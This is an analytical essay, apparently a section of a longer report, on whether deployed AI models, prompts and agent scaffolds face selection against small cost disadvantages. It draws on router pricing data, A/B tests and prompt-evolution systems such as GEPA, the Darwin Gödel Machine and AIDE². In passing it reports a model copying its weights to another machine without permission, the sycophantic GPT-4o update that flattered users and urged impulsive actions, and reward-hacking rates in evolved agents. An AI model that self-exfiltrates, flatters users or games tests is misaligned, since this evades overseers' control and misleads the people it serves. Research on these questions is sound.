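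The fourfold difference gives a very rough idea of how users respond to model size. If the typical models in the two groups differ thirtyfold in size, and the same relationship holds for small differences, a model that is 2% larger would get about 0.8% fewer downloads. Users' aversion to cost may be stronger than this suggests, because larger models are usually more capable, or weaker, because some downloads of small models are automatic. If successors were proportional to downloads, this 0.8% disadvantage would take about 1,100 rounds to reduce the larger type from 99% to 1%. That is nearly 30 times the depth of the deepest family trees that Laufer and colleagues found.

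## Deployed copies of a model

A company that serves a model to customers starts more copies of it when demand rises and stops some when demand falls. Starting, stopping or restarting copies is not a round of selection, because the copies do not differ. If the company restarted every copy once an hour, counting each restart as a generation would wrongly give 8,760 generations a year, more than nine times the 914 rounds needed to remove a trait with a 1% disadvantage.

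A server starts a copy by reading the weight file into memory. The copy answers requests without changing the file, so the next copy starts from the same weights. Among the ways a language model could reproduce, Hintze lists copying the weight file as the only one that produces no variation, and concludes that a model reproducing this way cannot evolve. The same applies to a model that copies its own file to another machine without permission, as in the experiments that Müller and colleagues cite. Such a model could become very common and do a lot of damage, but all its copies would have the same weights.

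Copies behave differently because they receive different requests and generate text partly at random. But new copies don't inherit these differences. If every hour an operator shut down the 10% of copies that had used the most tokens, average token use would not fall, because the replacements would have the same weights as the copies they replaced.

### The agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the roughly 10,000 agents that found the Navier–Stokes solution were one of several groups, and agents could exchange messages within their own group. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that smooth flows stay smooth and others to disprove it. The disproof arrived 88 hours after the first agents were launched, and many agents spent part of that time on other problems.

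OpenAI deliberately carried findings from one group to another twice. After nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, it moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later, it used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and wrote follow-up prompts based on them. Agents may also have passed findings to each other many more times within the groups, since they sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes.

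Lo and Zhao write that the search "resembles evolution", which is a fair description of the approaches. But the agents themselves did not evolve, because one agent's good idea did not change the weights the next agent started with.

The weights did change during the project, because OpenAI was still training the model. It had started the training on 28 August, four days before it launched the agents, and it moved them to a further-trained version when one became available. In this account, the new version replaced the old one without any competition between agents with different weights. OpenAI does not say whether the agents' own work went into the training. If it did, successful attempts could have influenced a later model.

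A small excess in token use would hardly have mattered to OpenAI. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, which Willison calculates would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, and a 2% excess about $130,000. OpenAI used a different model with unknown running costs, but Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives also put the cost in the "millions of dollars". OpenAI had started the project after hearing a rumour that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, so it had little reason to wait for a model that was 2% cheaper.

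The dispute over credit drew attention to another way deployed copies can affect later models. The rumour concerned the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on a closely related problem. OpenAI denied that it had looked at their work but could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. When a company trains on such data, what a copy writes for a customer can influence the next model, but selection occurs only if the company prefers some records to others.

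### Memories and skill files

Copies with the same weights can differ in a lasting way if they read different saved text. Some products let a model save notes about a user and read them in later conversations. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that user memory sometimes worsened ChatGPT's sycophancy, its tendency to flatter and agree with people, although OpenAI had no evidence of a general increase.

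A memory that stays with one user changes over time but does not compete with other users' memories. Skill files, which contain instructions for a particular type of task, could compete more easily. Suppose that copies write different skill files after finishing a task, and that an operator compares the files and gives new copies the ones that have worked best. This would be a round of selection among files, much like selection among prompts, while the weights stayed the same.

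Such a file can also be wasteful because each copy has to read it. If a task normally uses 25,000 tokens, a 500-token file adds 2%. An operator who counted tokens could choose a shorter file that worked equally well, but one who looked only at success rates would have no reason to.

### How routers divide the work

The copies of a model do not evolve, but the share of work each model receives can change from week to week. Some of these changes come from *routers*, programs that send each request to one of several models, or to one of several companies that host the same model. OpenRouter, for example, sells access to hundreds of models through a single interface. Its customers can choose both the model and the host, or let OpenRouter's program choose a host based on price, speed and other features.

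A product can also contain its own router, which might send easy requests to a cheap model and difficult ones to a better model without notifying the user. Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics* cites a claim by the company Ramp that its internal router cuts its AI costs by more than 25%. Such savings are possible because some models can cost many times more than others.

The router's rule determines how much a small difference in price matters. Suppose two hosts are equally good and one charges 1% more. If the router always picks the cheapest host, the more expensive one gets no requests. If the router divides requests in inverse proportion to price, the more expensive host gets 49.75% of them. If the router considers only quality, each host gets half.

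The prices a router compares may also not reflect the waste. If two models have the same price per token but one writes 2% more tokens, a router that compares posted prices would treat them as equally expensive. It could detect the difference if it recorded the bill for each completed task instead.

### How usage responds to price

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter. Across models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. At that rate, a model that cost 2% more would be used about 0.1% less. But better models tend to cost more and attract more users, which can hide customers' reluctance to pay more.

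In their study, OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z advise developers to use several models and stay flexible. OpenRouter has a commercial interest in that advice because it sells the routing that makes this convenient and charges a 5.5% fee when customers buy credit.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found a much stronger response to price when they compared hosts of the same open-weight model. Using 32,539 daily observations from OpenRouter, they estimated that a 1% higher price reduces a host's token volume by about 1.1% (95% interval roughly 0.7% to 1.5%). Without adjusting for differences between models, they estimated a reduction of only 0.55%. They caution that some of the response may come from OpenRouter's own program, which takes price into account when customers let it choose the host.

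The stronger estimate is the better guide to how buyers respond to price when quality is the same, but it doesn't measure competition between different weights, because all the hosts in such a comparison run the same model. If the model has a tendency that makes every answer 2% longer, customers who move to a cheaper host still get the longer answers.

The effect of price on share also stays constant over time instead of compounding as it does in the formula for rounds of selection. Demirer and colleagues estimated how much use goes with a given price. If a host stays 1% more expensive than an otherwise identical rival, it gets about 1.1% less work than the rival this year and about 1.1% less than the rival next year. Its share would keep shrinking only if each loss made the next one more likely, which could happen if customers follow OpenRouter's public rankings of models by use, or if hosts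 spend their income on more capacity.

Expensive models have kept plenty of customers despite much larger price differences. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 87% less than closed ones with similar test scores but received only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. Suppliers of closed models also rarely change their prices. Weighted by use, closed-model prices changed in 0.9% of weekly observations, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models. A supplier that saves 1% on compute may therefore never pass the saving on to customers.

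Customers respond to large discounts. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* examined discounts that OpenAI offered on GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna from 27 July to 14 August 2026. Daily token use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, but only 1.1-fold for Sol, which stayed at its list price. Most of the gain in share came from other companies' models. Nearly a third of the users who tried a discounted model kept using it, and OpenRouter reported that average daily use was even higher after the discounts ended, mostly because of a few very large customers. These results are a poor guide to the effect of a 2% price difference, because the discounts were well publicised and a few customers had such a large effect on use.

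OpenRouter's customers are probably more sensitive to price than most. According to YipitData, the average price they paid per token fell by about 15% in the first three months of 2026 as they moved to cheaper models, while large companies continued to prefer the most capable ones.

A model's share also depends on how one measures it. In April 2026, Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) put Anthropic at 12.3% of tokens but 46.3% of spending. Aubakirova and colleagues and Demirer and colleagues both measured use in tokens, which favours wordy models. If a model starts writing 2% more for the same tasks and loses no customers, its output tokens rise by 2%, which counts as an increase in fitness by that measure even though the extra text is wasteful.

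### How long users stay

The investor Tunguz (2025) reads OpenRouter's charts as showing that most models lose 60% to 70% of their users within the first month. In the study by Aubakirova and colleagues, the groups that stayed longest were people who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, and about 40% of them were still active in the fifth month. Some users of DeepSeek's models left and later came back, apparently after trying the alternatives.

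This turnover gives users many chances to choose, but they often choose a new model. Demirer and colleagues report that the ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of its tokens, and that none of them had existed in February. A model with a 1% cost advantage has little time to benefit if a better one replaces it within months.

Businesses seem to switch models less often. In Demirer and colleagues' data from Microsoft's cloud service, more than half of firms used only one model in a given month, and most of the others used a single model for more than 90% of their work. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found old and new versions of open-weight models in use at the same time, and suggests that customers' existing software influences which model they choose.

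Switching models in the middle of a task can be expensive even when the other model is cheaper, because providers charge much less for text they have recently processed and still hold in a cache. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compared sending a conversation of 100,000 tokens to a DeepSeek model that had it cached and to a Qwen model that did not. Qwen's uncached input price was about 20 times DeepSeek's cached price, and Qwen's software split the same text into 1.38 times as many tokens. Together, these differences would make Qwen about 28 times as expensive, although the gap in the measured charges was smaller. If neither model had cached the conversation, Qwen would have cost 44% less. A customer in the middle of a long conversation would therefore not lose the cache by switching models just to save 2%.

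### Live tests and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Companies can also compare versions of a model without waiting for customers to switch. In an *A/B test*, a company gives one version to some users and another version to others, then compares the results. If it assigns users at random, differences in the results should come from the versions and not the users.

OpenAI ran such an A/B test before it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. After withdrawing the update, it explained that its staff test many small training changes separately, combine them into one candidate and then evaluate that candidate. The A/B test's measures include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers and patterns of use. OpenAI does not mention cost among them.

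User approval influenced this update twice. During training, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. A small group of users then tried the finished candidate and responded well. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it because of the positive results. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began returning users to the previous version on 28 April.

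This was a round of selection for user approval, and the company then overruled its result. In such a test, a wasteful trait could spread if people liked its effects. For example, longer and warmer answers might win approval while using more compute. A trait with no visible effect could also spread by hitchhiking alongside one that users liked. OpenAI thought the sycophancy might have come from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial individually, and an A/B test of the combined candidate cannot show what each change contributed.

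Live tests of this kind also provide few rounds of selection. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch, far too few to remove a trait with a 5% disadvantage.

### How many tasks reveal a small cost

An A/B test that did measure cost could detect very small differences if the service were large enough. Costs vary widely between tasks, because one user asks for a word and another for a complete program. Suppose that the standard deviation of cost per task is twice the mean. The number of tasks that each version must complete is then approximately

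n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2 / d)²

where d is the difference in mean cost as a fraction of the mean. The number 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when the versions cost the same, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. For a difference of 1%, the formula gives about 630,000 tasks per version.

| Difference in mean cost | Tasks per version |
|---|---|
| 35% | about 500 |
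| 5% | 25,000 |
| 2% | 157,000 |
| 1% | 630,000 |
| 0.35% | 5.1 million |

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when the GPT-4o update went wrong, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If 1% of them tried each version and each person completed one task, a week's test could detect a difference of about 0.35%. The test would be less sensitive if a few very large tasks made costs more variable than assumed here. Multiple tasks from one person also add less information than the same number of tasks from different people.

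A benchmark of 500 tasks could detect only cost differences of about 35% or more if the two versions worked on different tasks. Running both on the same tasks helps because differences in difficulty then largely cancel out. If the two versions' costs have a correlation of 0.9 across tasks, 500 shared tasks can reveal a difference of about 11%, but detecting a 1% difference still takes about 63,000 tasks. Most benchmarks are far smaller, so a large service can detect small cost differences that they would miss.

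Most customers, like the benchmark, cannot detect that one model writes 2% more than another. A business that tries both on a few hundred jobs cannot identify the wordier one from its bills, even if it is keen to save money. The supplier can, but only if it includes cost in the comparison.

### Acting on a measured cost

A company may save money most easily by running a model more efficiently without changing its weights. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* reports that improvements to kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics processors, helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol itself to find calculations that the servers could do in advance, skip or run in parallel (Willison, 2026). On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of Terra by 20% and that of Luna by 80%. The efficiency improvements make each copy cheaper to run but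 do not alter what the model has learned, so a wasteful goal in the weights would remain.

A 2% excess may still be worth removing from a large service. If a company spends $1 billion a year running a model, the excess costs it $20 million. An A/B test can show that one version costs more, but not which of its many differences is responsible. The company could choose the cheaper version, which would be a round of selection on cost. It could also find the wasteful behavior and train it out of the next version, which would involve no selection. Or it could keep the more expensive version because users like it better.

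## Prompts and scaffolds

A company can also change how a model behaves without changing its weights, by rewriting its prompt or scaffold. A *prompt* is the text used to instruct a model. A *scaffold*, or harness, is the code, prompts, tools and memory that turn a model into an agent.

Prompts and scaffolds can go through a round of selection in minutes. They are ordinary files, so copying them takes almost no effort, and a language model can write a new version in one reply. If the task has an automatic score, such as whether a program passes its tests, nobody has to read the results. No weights need training between rounds. In Lo and Zhao's model of agent-directed search, an agent should try more variants when each trial takes fewer resources, and a change of wording is among the least demanding variants to try.

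### How GEPA evolves a prompt

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for evolving the prompts of a system that calls a language model one or more times, without changing the model's weights. The developer supplies example tasks, a score for each answer and, where possible, written feedback, such as a compiler's error message. GEPA uses some of the examples to get feedback and the rest to compare prompts. It then repeats five steps.

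1. It picks a parent from a pool of prompts. For every comparison question, it finds the prompts with the best score. It then drops any prompt that another one beats overall, and draws one of the rest at random, favouring those that lead on more questions.
2. It runs the parent on three feedback examples and records the model's reasoning, the output of any tools and the feedback.
3. A language model reads this record and rewrites one of the system's prompts.
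4. GEPA runs the new version on the same three examples and discards it if the score does not improve.
5. If the score does improve, the new version joins the pool, and GEPA tests it on all the comparison questions.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score. The prompts differ, GEPA compares them, and each new prompt builds on its parent, so the process passes the first three tests for a round of selection.

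A rejected version needs only six runs of the system and one rewrite. If each run takes 20 seconds and the three examples run in parallel, that is about a minute. An accepted version needs far more runs because it is also tested on the comparison questions, which numbered between 45 and 300 for the six tasks in the experiments. On HoVer, a fact-checking task with 300 comparison questions, the budget of 7,051 runs allowed at most 22 accepted prompts. By the same calculation, the maximum for each of the six tasks was between 10 and 35. The number of successive generations is lower because several prompts can share a parent.

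These few rounds raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score on the six tasks from 53.0 to 65.2, and the searches together cost $86. Qwen3-8B's average rose from 45.2 to 54.9. Training its weights with GRPO, which used 24,000 runs per task, raised the average to 48.9. GRPO did better than the search on one of the six tasks, a set of competition mathematics problems.

Step 4 is much too coarse to detect a small difference. If the parent answers 60% of questions correctly and each answer is right or wrong independently, a new prompt that is no better outscores its parent on a three-question test 34% of the time. A prompt that answers 61% correctly does so 35% of the time. A comparison on 300 questions is more precise, but its standard error is still nearly three percentage points.

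Variety in the pool also matters. On four tasks with Qwen3-8B, GEPA gained 12.4 points on average. A version that always rewrote the prompt with the best average score gained only 6.1, because it tended to use up its budget rewriting one prompt that it could not improve.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Boudry discussed as a case of breeding by humans, evolves a whole scaffold. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started it with a simple coding agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. They ran it for 80 iterations, each producing one new agent.

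In each iteration, the program draws a parent from an archive of earlier agents. OpenAI's o1 model reads logs of the parent's failures and proposes one improvement, which the parent writes into a copy of its own code. The program tests the child on ten coding tasks, and on 50 more if the child can still edit code. Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The others leave no successors. In the run on SWE-bench Verified, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, so about 41 joined the archive.

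The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves 49% of tasks has a weight 5% lower than one that solves 50%. A first working child halves an agent's weight, which gives less explored lines a chance. An agent that uses 5% more tokens to reach the same score has exactly the same weight as its rival.

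The best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks in the test, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The archive seems to have helped, since a version that always chose the best agent as the parent reached only 39.7% on SWE-bench. Two agents in the line that led to the best one scored lower than their parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have rejected them.

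The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, with a new agent produced about every four hours. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350. A round of scaffold selection therefore takes minutes only if the tests are short, even if an agent can rewrite its code quickly.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two later variations. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its whole line of descendants, much like Harris's lineage exponent. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a task. If it adopts each change without comparing alternatives, those changes are development rather than rounds of selection.

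### AIDE² and its seven successors

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from Weco AI. It evolves the scaffold of an agent that improves computer programs, for example by making a machine-learning model more accurate. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, proposes changes to the code of another, which runs on Gemini 3 Flash. The changed agent then works on a fixed set of tasks, and AIDE² grades its solutions on data the agent could not see. AIDE² keeps a change only if the grade beats the best so far.

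In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 changes and accepted seven, each of which became the parent of the next candidates. The run therefore contained 99 comparisons but seven generations. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Two other runs accepted only two and four changes.

The seven accepted changes raised the grade by an average of 0.011 each, or about 1.5% of its starting value. Srikanth and colleagues regard differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as noise, so this process cannot reliably select a change that improves the grade by 0.5%. It can also accept a worthless change by chance and then build on it.

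Inert code can survive selection in a scaffold by hitchhiking, as an inert trait can in an organism. The final agent, AIDE₈₅, has a rule intended to stop it from choosing a solution that scored high by luck. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on later test runs, it never changed the agent's choice. They do not know which other parts of the code are leftovers of this kind.

### Whether the score includes cost

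GEPA's search scores only the quality of the answers, and its prompts grow longer. In one system, the original prompt for writing a search query was a single nine-word sentence, and the evolved version runs to several hundred words even when abridged. The growth comes partly from directed variation, because the model that rewrites the prompts is told to include all the specialised facts it can find about the task. Selection for quality did nothing to limit the added length.

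An output token from GPT-6.2 Astra costs five times as much as an input token. Adding 600 tokens to the prompt therefore raises the cost of a task by 12% if the model writes 1,000 tokens and reads little else, though caching would reduce the increase. But if the longer prompt raised accuracy from 53.0% to 65.2%, as GEPA's average score rose, each correct answer would cost about 9% less.

Agrawal and colleagues stress that their prompts are up to 9.2 times shorter than those of MIPROv2, an earlier method that also optimizes only for quality. MIPROv2 fills its prompts with worked examples, which take more space than instructions. Two searches that ignore cost can therefore produce prompts that differ greatly in how much they cost to run, depending on the kind of text each search tries.

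Extra text can also be a severe disadvantage, even when it uses hardly any tokens. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score so that GEPA searched for bad prompts, it found one that added trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins to the usual instructions. With that prompt, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied a placeholder from the instructions instead of giving an answer.

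The Darwin Gödel Machine's score also excluded cost. Zhang and colleagues report that its better agents cost more to run than the first one, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. One improvement was to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt. Selection favoured this because it raised the score, even though three full attempts cost about three times as much as one. As in Harris's model, the time limit on each run penalises only agents that exceed it.

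AIDE² gives each agent a fixed number of dollars per task to pay for its tokens and for running its programs. The first agent put the full history of its attempts into most prompts, but the search led to AIDE₈₅, which uses a short summary instead. By the end of a run, AIDE₈₅'s prompts were 7 times smaller on one benchmark and about 50 times smaller on two others. AIDE² also tried several ways of combining answers from repeated model calls but kept none of them. According to its own analyses, the extra calls used money that could have gone to further search.

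An agent with a fixed budget spends what it saves on more attempts, so the saving did not make tasks cheaper. Lower cost was also only one advantage of short prompts. The first agent sometimes stopped early because its prompt had exceeded the model's input limit. On FML-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks where each agent had a fixed number of steps rather than a fixed budget, AIDE₈₅ still scored 19.9% against the first agent's 15.0%. By Godfrey-Smith's causal condition, only part of the success of short prompts may count as selection for low cost.

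The selection pressure against a small increase in cost can be estimated from ALE-Bench, a set of programming contest problems. With Gemini 3 Flash, AIDE₈₅ scored 1,790 on a budget of $5 per run and 1,858 on a budget of $20 and a longer time limit. If every doubling of the budget adds the same number of points, a trait that makes each step 2% more expensive lowers the score by about one point. Over 100 runs, the $5 result had a standard error of nine points. To pick the cheaper agent 95% of the time, a developer would need roughly 47,000 runs of each, at a cost of more than $200,000 per agent. Cost therefore affects scores under a fixed budget, but a 2% difference has almost no chance of changing which agent is selected.

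Every prompt that AIDE₈₅ uses for writing code includes a fixed reminder that hidden data will determine the score and that the model should prefer solutions that work in general. On a separate set of tasks, its rate of reward hacking (scoring well on a test without achieving the test's purpose) was 32%, compared with 55% for the first agent. Srikanth and colleagues cannot say which changes lowered the rate. The reminder survived a search with a limited budget even though it adds tokens to each of these prompts, possibly because general solutions also do better on hidden data.

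### Searches and rankings that count money

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) made an early case for measuring agents by both accuracy and cost. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, they found that one agent could cost almost 100 times as much as another with similar accuracy. Simple strategies, such as trying again after a failed test, did about as well as elaborate agents.

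They also changed a prompt search to look for low cost as well as accuracy, partly by varying the number of examples in the prompt. On a question-answering task, this cut running costs by about half with GPT-3.5 and about 40% with Llama 3 70B, again far more than 1% or 2%, at similar accuracy. Unlike AIDE², this search made each task cheaper, because it did not give the savings back to the agent. The result is good evidence that searching for accuracy alone can leave a lot of waste in a prompt.

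*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor et al., 2025) reports cost alongside accuracy for agents on nine benchmarks. Its 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. In most comparisons, setting the model to reason for longer lowered accuracy. Users of such a ranking can avoid paying more for a worse result, but they still have to decide how much weight to give cost.

People choosing a scaffold may reasonably give little weight to a superfluous instruction, because changing the scaffold can greatly affect results. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an agent can work out how to act in unfamiliar interactive environments. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. A buyer who cared only about points per dollar would accept a cost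 up to 59% higher for the second result. A superfluous instruction that added 1% to the cost would hardly affect which harness that buyer chose.

### What survives a change of model

When a company replaces its model, it can keep its prompts and scaffold. The new system inherits that text exactly, including any waste, but the text may not have the same effect on the new model. The table shows how much evolved prompts and scaffolds improved scores, both with the model used in the search and with other models.

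| Search | Gain with the original model | Gain with other models |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA, six tasks | 9.6 points (Qwen3-8B) | 9.0 (GPT-4.1 mini) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | 30.0 points (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 40.5 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), 10.0 (o3-mini) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot | 16.5 points (o3-mini) | 1.3 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 1.2 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |

GEPA's prompts transferred well, although prompts evolved directly for GPT-4.1 mini gained 12.2 points. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results are mixed. Zhang and colleagues conclude from both benchmarks that the improvements generalise, but the Polyglot figures are weak support because a gain of 1.3 points is only about three of 225 tasks.

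AIDE₈₅ outperformed the first agent when both ran on several models that were not used to select it. With Claude Fable 5, however, it showed no clear gain on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. On ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash with the evolved scaffold scored 1,858, while the much more expensive Fable 5 with the original scaffold scored 1,796 on the same budget.

Instructions can outlast the model they were written for. A warning that corrected an old model's mistake may do nothing for its replacement and still add tokens to every call. A search could remove the warning only if it tested a prompt without it and could detect the reduction in tokens.

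AIDE², GEPA and the Darwin Gödel Machine do not select against a goal in the weights, because each compares candidates that run on the same model. A search could find a prompt that stops the goal from affecting the answers. If the goal normally makes a model write 20 unnecessary tokens, a five-token instruction that prevents this would save 15 tokens overall. The goal would remain in the weights, and the behaviour could return if someone used the model with a different prompt.

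### Rounds in a search and rounds of adoption

The searches described here had few successive rounds. AIDE² had seven and GEPA had at most 35. The Darwin Gödel Machine had no more than about 40, and probably far fewer because its archive branched. At seven rounds every eight days, the 914 rounds that remove a trait with a 1% disadvantage would take almost three years of continuous searching, and the 179 rounds needed at a 5% disadvantage would take about 205 days.

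Rounds from separate searches add up only if each search starts from the last one's result, and these three all started from a deliberately simple prompt or agent. Automated prompt search dates from about 2022. If a team had run four searches a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2026, starting each from the previous winner and accepting ten changes per search, it would have completed 160 rounds. Over that many rounds, a type with a 5% disadvantage would fall from 99% of a large population to about 3%, while a type with a 1% disadvantage would fall only to 95%. But a search that keeps one winner based on a noisy score selects much less reliably than a large population does, and most of these rounds would not have compared cost.

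An agent or scaffold that wins a search may still go unused. Zhang and colleagues did not deploy their agents for real software development. Srikanth and colleagues warn that evolved scaffolds are complicated and hard to interpret, which makes them harder to fit into existing products.

Adoption by users is slower. People have copied and adapted one another's prompts since GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a model could learn a task from instructions and a few examples in its input. No one has published a count of these rounds of selection, so any figure is a guess. If users compared their prompts with the alternatives every three months, there would have been about 26 rounds by the end of 2026. If they did so every month, there would have been about 78.

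| Rounds of adoption since mid-2020 | Costly share at s = 1%, from 99% | Costly share at s = 5%, from 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 26 (every three months) | 98.7% | 96.3% |
| 78 (every month) | 97.8% | 64% |

Even these modest declines depend on users noticing the disadvantage and choosing accordingly. Trying two prompts on a few dozen tasks gives far too little data to detect a 5% difference.
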